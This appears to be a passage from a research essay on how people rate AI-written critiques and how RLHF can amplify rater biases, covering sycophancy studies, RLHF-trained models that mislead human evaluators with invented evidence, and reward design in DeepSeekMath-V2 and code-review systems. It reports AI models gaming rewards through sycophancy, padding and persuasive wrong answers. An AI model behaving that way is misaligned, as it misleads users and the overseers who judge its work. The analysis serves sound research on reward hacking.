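The argument fails because Premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it, just as an atheist can accept that a neighbor believes in God. The premise contains the word "ought", but it isn't a claim that anyone ought to do anything.

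Another critique, which got overall scores of 0.95, 1 and 1, identifies Premise 2 as the problem. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Anyone who accepts Premise 2 in this sense has already accepted a moral claim. The two critiques begin in almost the same words and both say the argument hides an "ought" in its premises, so a hurried rater might well have given them similar scores. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the failed critique 0.9 and praised its precision.

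The raters' explanation is convincing, but philosophers are still debating arguments of this kind. Pigden (2026) discusses one by Nelson, which uses the notion of truth to derive a moral conclusion from non-moral premises. In Pigden's view, if calling a statement true adds nothing to it, then the "ought" in Nelson's premises is used as well as mentioned. The failed critique is closer to this view than a score of 0 would suggest. But it offers no theory of truth to support its claim, and it locates the error in the premise that merely reports a belief.

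Even here, the raters didn't quite follow the rubric, despite several pages of instructions. A critique with no correct content should always get 0 for strength, but Nguyen gave this one 0 for correctness and 0.1 for strength.

### Dead weight and padding

The dead-weight score directly counters padding. Raters look for text that makes no argument, doesn't clarify the critique and gives no information about whether the position is correct. A typical example is the complaint that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", unless the critique also explains which complexities and why they matter. Remarks about tone usually count as dead weight too, as do plainly irrelevant claims.

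Much of the padding in the NeurIPS trial, such as the copied abstracts, would count as dead weight. If all the added text was dead weight and the original reviews had none, the padded versions should score about 0.65. The NeurIPS raters were not asked about filler, and they gave the padded versions higher scores for coverage.

However, the rubric doesn't by default count a bad argument, or an extra sentence that elaborates on a point, as dead weight. A model could therefore pad a critique with unneeded explanation or weak objections without raising its dead weight score, though raters can still lower the overall score for these faults. Every rater gave 0 for dead weight to all the critiques printed in the paper, so these examples don't show how raters score real filler.

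### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of ratings with a weighted sum:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × product + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the two raters' scores. For the approval-voting critique, Cooper and Oesterheld differ by 0.06 overall and 0.127 on the product, and agree on everything else. The result is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.127, or about 0.055. If the rater used as the reference scored clarity below 0.5, the measure uses only the clarity and overall scores, since ratings of an incomprehensible critique mean little.

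Oesterheld's and Cooper's scores differed by 0.139 on average across the 209 critiques they both rated. Nguyen's scores differed from Cooper's by 0.151 and Kastner's by 0.159 on the critiques they shared with her. GPT-5, the best AI judge tested, differed from her by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same three sets. All three raters were therefore closer to Cooper than the model was, but the measure doesn't correct for chance. The average overall score was a little above 0.3, so two people who expected most critiques to be weak would often give similar scores without reading closely.

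The team has since adopted a simpler measure, which the research group Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Based on how much the experts agree with each other, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal ratings would correlate with the experts' ratings at only about 0.85.

In the simple model of quality plus noise, squaring this correlation gives the share of the variance in ratings that comes from quality, about 72%. The corresponding figure for one outside rater at NeurIPS was 34%. More careful rating probably explains some of the difference, but the critiques in this dataset also range from worthless to decisive, which makes them easier to tell apart than ordinary peer reviews.

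### Does discussion bring raters nearer the truth?

When raters gave very different scores, they discussed their reasons. A rater who had overlooked something could then add a revised rating, and the dataset kept the original. This procedure increases agreement, but not necessarily accuracy. For example, if a critique deserves 0.1 and two raters give it 0.2 and 0.8, their average error is 0.4. If they then compromise on 0.5, they agree perfectly, but their average error is still 0.4.

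To see how much discussion changed ratings, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated 43 and 23. They rated without seeing one another's scores, then discussed the scores for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They were told to change a score because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

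The table shows how far various ratings were from the raters' average after discussion, using the weighted measure:

| Ratings | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after rechecking them alone | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's. She could consult the best AI judges but found that they added little. Her revised scores were much closer to the group's eventual average. If careful thought alone moves a rater towards the view that a group later reaches, that view isn't just a product of social pressure.

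But that average includes Cooper's own final scores, which could explain the result. Suppose the other three raters average 0.40, and Cooper changes a 0.30 to a 0.50. The change brings her no closer to them. But if nobody changes a score afterwards, the average of all four is 0.425, so her distance from it falls from 0.125 to 0.075, almost the same drop as in the table. Comparing her rechecked scores with the other raters' first scores would avoid this problem, and the dataset contains the ratings needed to do so.

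The causes of disagreement are better evidence that discussion helped. Raters had often read a position or a critique differently, or had misjudged what proportion of a critique's claims were correct. People can correct such mistakes by rereading the text, even if nobody knows the answer to the philosophical question. In one case, raters with opposite views on a critique's conclusion ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was, which suggests they weren't just rating it by whether they liked the conclusion.

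Three large disagreements remained. In one, each side still found the other's interpretation implausible. Another was about a critique of the claim that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique an overall score of 0.35, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The scores differed because the raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

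The remaining dispute was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Raters disagreed about how far this objection had already been taken into account, in the sense that anyone who made such a proposal would have known about it and thought the benefits were worth it.

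If the raters had only been conforming to one another, they would probably have settled these disputes too. Discussion seems to have worked best on misreadings and miscounts, where one side could show the other what it had missed. The raters couldn't establish whose intuition about the missing legs was right, and that critique may not have a correct score.

A stronger test would have two groups rate the same critiques and discuss them, with no contact between the groups. If discussion exposes real errors, the groups' average ratings should be closer together afterwards than before. If it only produces agreement within each group, the groups could settle on different ratings. The groups would need to come from different schools of thought, since two groups with the same assumptions could converge on the same mistake.

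### One main rater and a small circle

Judging by the published counts, at least 600 of the 951 critiques had only one rater, nearly always Cooper, so there was no discussion that could have corrected the rating. The team also used Cooper's ratings alone as the standard for its main ranking of AI judges. In the example about freedom, that standard would have counted a judge as wrong for agreeing with the other three raters.

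Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner work on a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They are all interested in decision theory and AI safety, and may also share views about what makes an argument good. They acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more over intuitions. Their agreement is strong evidence that people with similar training can apply the rubric consistently, but much weaker evidence that a theologian or a trial lawyer would give the same scores.

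*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveys similar datasets, examines what each reveals about its raters, and includes a pilot study on why the choice of raters matters. Cooper and colleagues are unusually open about their raters, since they name them and keep their individual scores. However, the team limits access to the full dataset mostly to people and organizations it knows or can easily assess, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early version the team called "half-baked".

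### Guessing the source from the style

The rating form hid who had written each critique, but raters could often tell when an AI model had written it. Critiques by models were weak more often than others, while long critiques by the team were almost always strong. A rater who noticed this could predict many scores from style and length without following the argument. The paper also mentions no rule against raters scoring their own critiques, and OpenAI's contractors had tended to overrate theirs.

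Because of these patterns, the ratings alone can't show whether length influenced the raters. The team's long critiques may have scored high because they developed an argument fully, or partly because of their length and familiar style. Adding filler to some of these critiques and having a strong model rewrite others in a different style would separate these possibilities.

The model-written critiques also include many that are bad but look good to an AI judge, because of how the team chose them. It had models write a large number, then favored those on which its best AI judges disagreed, along with some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the effect on one AI judge, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. Among critiques that the human expert had scored 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones, compared with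 10% of the human-written ones.

After training on the human ratings, the judge gave none of these critiques such a high score. It also still predicted the ratings better than the untrained model did when the critiques were reworded, so it had learned more than their original phrasing. This is modest evidence that the human ratings reflect the content of the critiques, though the judge could have relied on length or other superficial features that rewording doesn't change.

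## Training AI systems on human approval, and expert ratings of proof critiques

The judge that Cooper and colleagues trained on human ratings only scores critiques. If a company uses such scores to train a critic, the critic can learn to write in the ways that the ratings are biased toward. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to raise the predicted ratings of its outputs.

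### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each correct complaint and subtracts 1 for each false one. Because raters slightly preferred longer lists, it also adds 0.2 points for every complaint, true or false. A critic has a complaint that is 45% likely to be correct. Without the bonus, including it would change the expected reward by

0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10.

With the bonus, the change is +0.10, so including a complaint that is probably false pays off.

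The same thing can happen without any bonus if raters don't notice that some complaints are false. If they give full credit to half of the false complaints, the gains and losses from false complaints cancel out. Any complaint with some chance of being correct is then worth including.

Training magnifies such small differences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of RLHF in which the probability of an output after training is proportional to

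(probability before training) × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose 20% of a critic's critiques contain a doubtful complaint before training. The reward model can't tell which of these complaints are true, so it scores all of these critiques 0.10 higher than the others.

| β | Critiques with a doubtful complaint |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
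| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 83% |

If the reward model learned from comparisons in the usual way, a gap of 0.10 means raters preferred the critique with the extra complaint 52.5% of the time, a preference so weak that few researchers would notice it in their data.

Training can make doubtful complaints more common even when raters punish blatant errors. Suppose one in ten doubtful complaints is absurd and lowers the reward by 2 points, while the others still raise it by 0.10. A doubtful complaint then lowers the reward by 0.11 on average. With β at 10, the share of critiques containing one still rises to 38%, because training removes the absurd complaints and keeps the plausible ones. Choosing the best of many critiques by predicted rating, as OpenAI did with summaries and with CriticGPT, also favors the plausible ones.

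Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on answers, not critiques. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several new replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

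They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers, but they did not test this. If so, that is another reason not to train critics on authors' ratings of reviews of their own papers.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's mistake, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. In the example with the table, a penalty of 0.10 for each doubtful complaint would keep the share of such complaints at 20%. However, complaints, unlike agreement with a mistake, aren't always faults, so penalizing every complaint would discourage real ones too. The penalty should apply only to false complaints, and someone or something has to identify them.

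### More convincing wrong answers, 2024

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. It also looked at answers rather than critiques, and it used small models that are long obsolete.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

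The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

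| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Rise in acceptance of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The figures for wrong outputs cover only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same questions. People accepted more of the outputs overall after training, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

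The raters were at least as careful with the trained models, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In the question task, the trained models' invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. As in the example with absurd complaints, training seems to have removed the mistakes that people notice and left others.

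Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the study's code, and their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports serious problems. The reward models for the question task saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

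They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the gain depended on access to the passage.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so people might find the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before, even though there are fewer of them. Their check of the programming task was also limited, although they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since people who rate answers often can't check everything.

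The criticism makes the 2024 results weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model is normally given the work it scores. They are better evidence about what happens when the reward doesn't depend on checking the facts. Ratings of critiques can be nearly as detached from the facts, because a rater who has no time to compare a critique with the code must judge it mostly by how plausible it sounds, much as the reward model scored arguments about a passage it wasn't given.

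*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of a model's answers receiving the evaluator's top rating rose sharply after RLHF, to more than 80%. In a test of product recommendations in a marketplace, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements.

### Expert ratings of proof critiques in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used human ratings to train an AI critic to invent fewer flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that could find errors in mathematical proofs without seeing a correct solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems and used an AI model to generate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).

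The critic read a proof, described any flaws and gave a score of its own. If the experts' score was s and the critic's was s′, its reward was

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the critique followed the required format.

This reward does not depend on the content of the critique. Suppose a proof deserves a 0 because its fourth step assumes what it is supposed to prove. A critic that misses this error, but wrongly reports a division by zero in the second step, can still receive the full reward by giving the proof a 0.

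The researchers therefore had experts rate critiques as well as proofs. A reported flaw counted as valid only if it existed and the critic had analyzed it accurately. The experts used three levels:

- 0: none of the reported flaws is valid.
- 0.5: some are valid and others aren't, or all are valid but the critique contains inaccurate wording or gives a score that doesn't fit the flaws.
- 1: all reported flaws are valid, and the wording and score are accurate.

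A critique that reported no flaws could also get a 1, even if the proof was obviously wrong.

A second model learned to give these ratings, and the researchers added its rating to the critic's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the second model's rating. The table shows the rewards for a proof that deserves a 0, assuming the format is right and the second model makes no mistakes.

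| Critique | Critic's score | Reward without R_meta | Reward with R_meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One real, fatal flaw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One real and one invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The experts' generous rule for critiques without complaints does little harm here. In the last row, the second model would give the critique a 1, but R_score is 0, so the product is also 0.

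The reward multiplies its parts, so a correct proof score can't make up for an entirely false critique. This reverses the incentive in the earlier example. If a critique already describes one fatal flaw and gives the right score, adding a complaint that is 45% likely to be valid lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73. Even a complaint that is 90% likely to be valid lowers it to 0.95.

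The safest strategy is therefore to report one flaw that is certain to be real and no others. This is enough to grade a proof, but someone repairing it needs to know about the other flaws. The penalty also doesn't grow with the number of false complaints, so a critique that identifies one real flaw gets 0.5 whether it also includes one invented flaw or five.

### Which figures come from people

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the second model rather than by experts, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the researchers added R_meta. Given the three levels, these averages imply that the second model scored between 15% and 30% of the critiques below the top level before the change, and between 4% and 8% afterwards.

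The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers had trained the critic to score well with the second model. Some of the gain could come from false complaints that this model doesn't recognize as false. The critic predicted the experts' scores for proofs as accurately as before, but this comparison measures its grading, not whether the flaws it reports exist.

Human ratings played a smaller part as the project went on. Shao and colleagues generated several critiques of each new proof and had the second model check the reported flaws repeatedly. If enough critiques with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no critique reported a valid flaw, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. The researchers say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no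 figures.

Critiques were also used to train a model that writes proofs and then criticizes its own work. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the reward for the self-critique. A fundamentally flawed proof could therefore earn up to 0.24 if the model accurately described the flaws, but nothing if it presented the proof as perfect. Experts gave the model's final proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. This result shows that the whole system worked well, but not how much of its success was due to fewer false complaints.

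### Checking an answer and checking a complaint

The raters in both studies judged correctness, and Wen and colleagues paid theirs more for correct judgments. Asking about correctness instead of overall quality is therefore not enough to protect against persuasive errors. Raters also need to be able to check what they are asked about. Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully, and passing a few simple tests doesn't prove that a program works.

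DeepSeek's experts had the narrower task of deciding whether a particular step in a proof had the flaw that a critique described. Shao and colleagues argue that this is easier than finding flaws from scratch, for both people and models. It isn't always easy, as OpenAI's engineers found with comments on unfamiliar code, but a proof normally contains everything needed to check it.

The two studies also used people at different stages. Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs after training, and found that the remaining errors had become more convincing. DeepSeek used expert ratings of critiques as training data and a model to measure the improvement. Neither study had experts rate critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which, using proofs whose flaws other experts had already established. If the experts in such a test accepted a larger share of the false complaints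 written after the change, the critic would have become more persuasive as well as more accurate.

### Penalties for false alarms in code review

OpenAI's formula for its code reviewer, which subtracts the costs of checking a comment and of false alarms, implies that a comment is worth making only if

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

Suppose a correct comment saves 30 minutes, checking it takes 5, and a false alarm loses another 30 through wasted work and reduced trust. The reviewer should then make the comment only if it is at least 58% likely to be correct, and should leave out one that is 45% likely. If a correct comment would save 300 minutes, the threshold falls to 11%, and the 45% comment is well worth making. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, this rule accounts for how serious a bug is. But Trębacz and colleagues present the formula as a goal for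 the reviewer and don't say that they used it directly as a training reward.

OpenAI accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. When OpenAI had engineers rate review comments on open-source code, ordinary GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It saw only the changed lines, while GPT-5-Codex, the model trained for code review, could look through the rest of the project and run the code. So training wasn't necessarily the only reason GPT-5-Codex did better. Trębacz and colleagues report separately that both the extra access and the training helped.

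When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses different checkers from the one that reviews real projects. The training checkers may raise more false alarms, because the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and they can use information about the task that a reviewer of real projects doesn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and review could fail at both. A model trained too heavily on that checker's judgments might write overly cautious or stylized code.

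Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs, then verify them to remove false alarms before any comments appear. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings incorrect. This figure is based on human judgements of individual findings, but an unmarked finding isn't necessarily right, since an engineer may have ignored it or believed it by mistake. Other engineers could check a random sample of the unmarked findings to estimate how many false ones the figure leaves out.
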